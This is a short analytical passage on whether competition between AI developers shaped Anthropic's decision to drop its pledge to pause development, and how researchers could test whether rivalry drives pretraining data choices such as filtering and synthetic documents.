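Competition clearly influenced Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause. The company cites other developers' actions as its reason, and an executive told TIME, according to the news site Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* also describes competition as the stated ground for the change, while criticising the company for abandoning earlier commitments. A company's own explanation is not conclusive, since blaming rivals is easier than admitting that a promise had become inconvenient, but this one matches what the race models predict.

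Competition made Anthropic unwilling to pledge in advance to pause whole development programmes, but the company later chose to delay a pretraining run by six weeks in a close race. We would expect this if companies value the freedom to change their minds, and it counts against measures that they can't reverse.

There is much less evidence that competition keeps developers from changing their pretraining data, because a company without rivals might behave the same way. It might decide against strict filtering because it can block dangerous requests on its own servers, leave out synthetic documents because the results so far are mixed, or prefer midtraining because a mistake there is easier to fix.

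To tell whether competition drives a company's choices, researchers would need records of those choices over several base models, and of how far ahead of or behind its rivals the company believed it was each time. If it loosened its filters or shortened its data work whenever a rival caught up, and the evidence about those methods hadn't changed, competition would be the likely cause. Evaluators working inside the companies could collect these records, but they would have to start before the next pretraining run.
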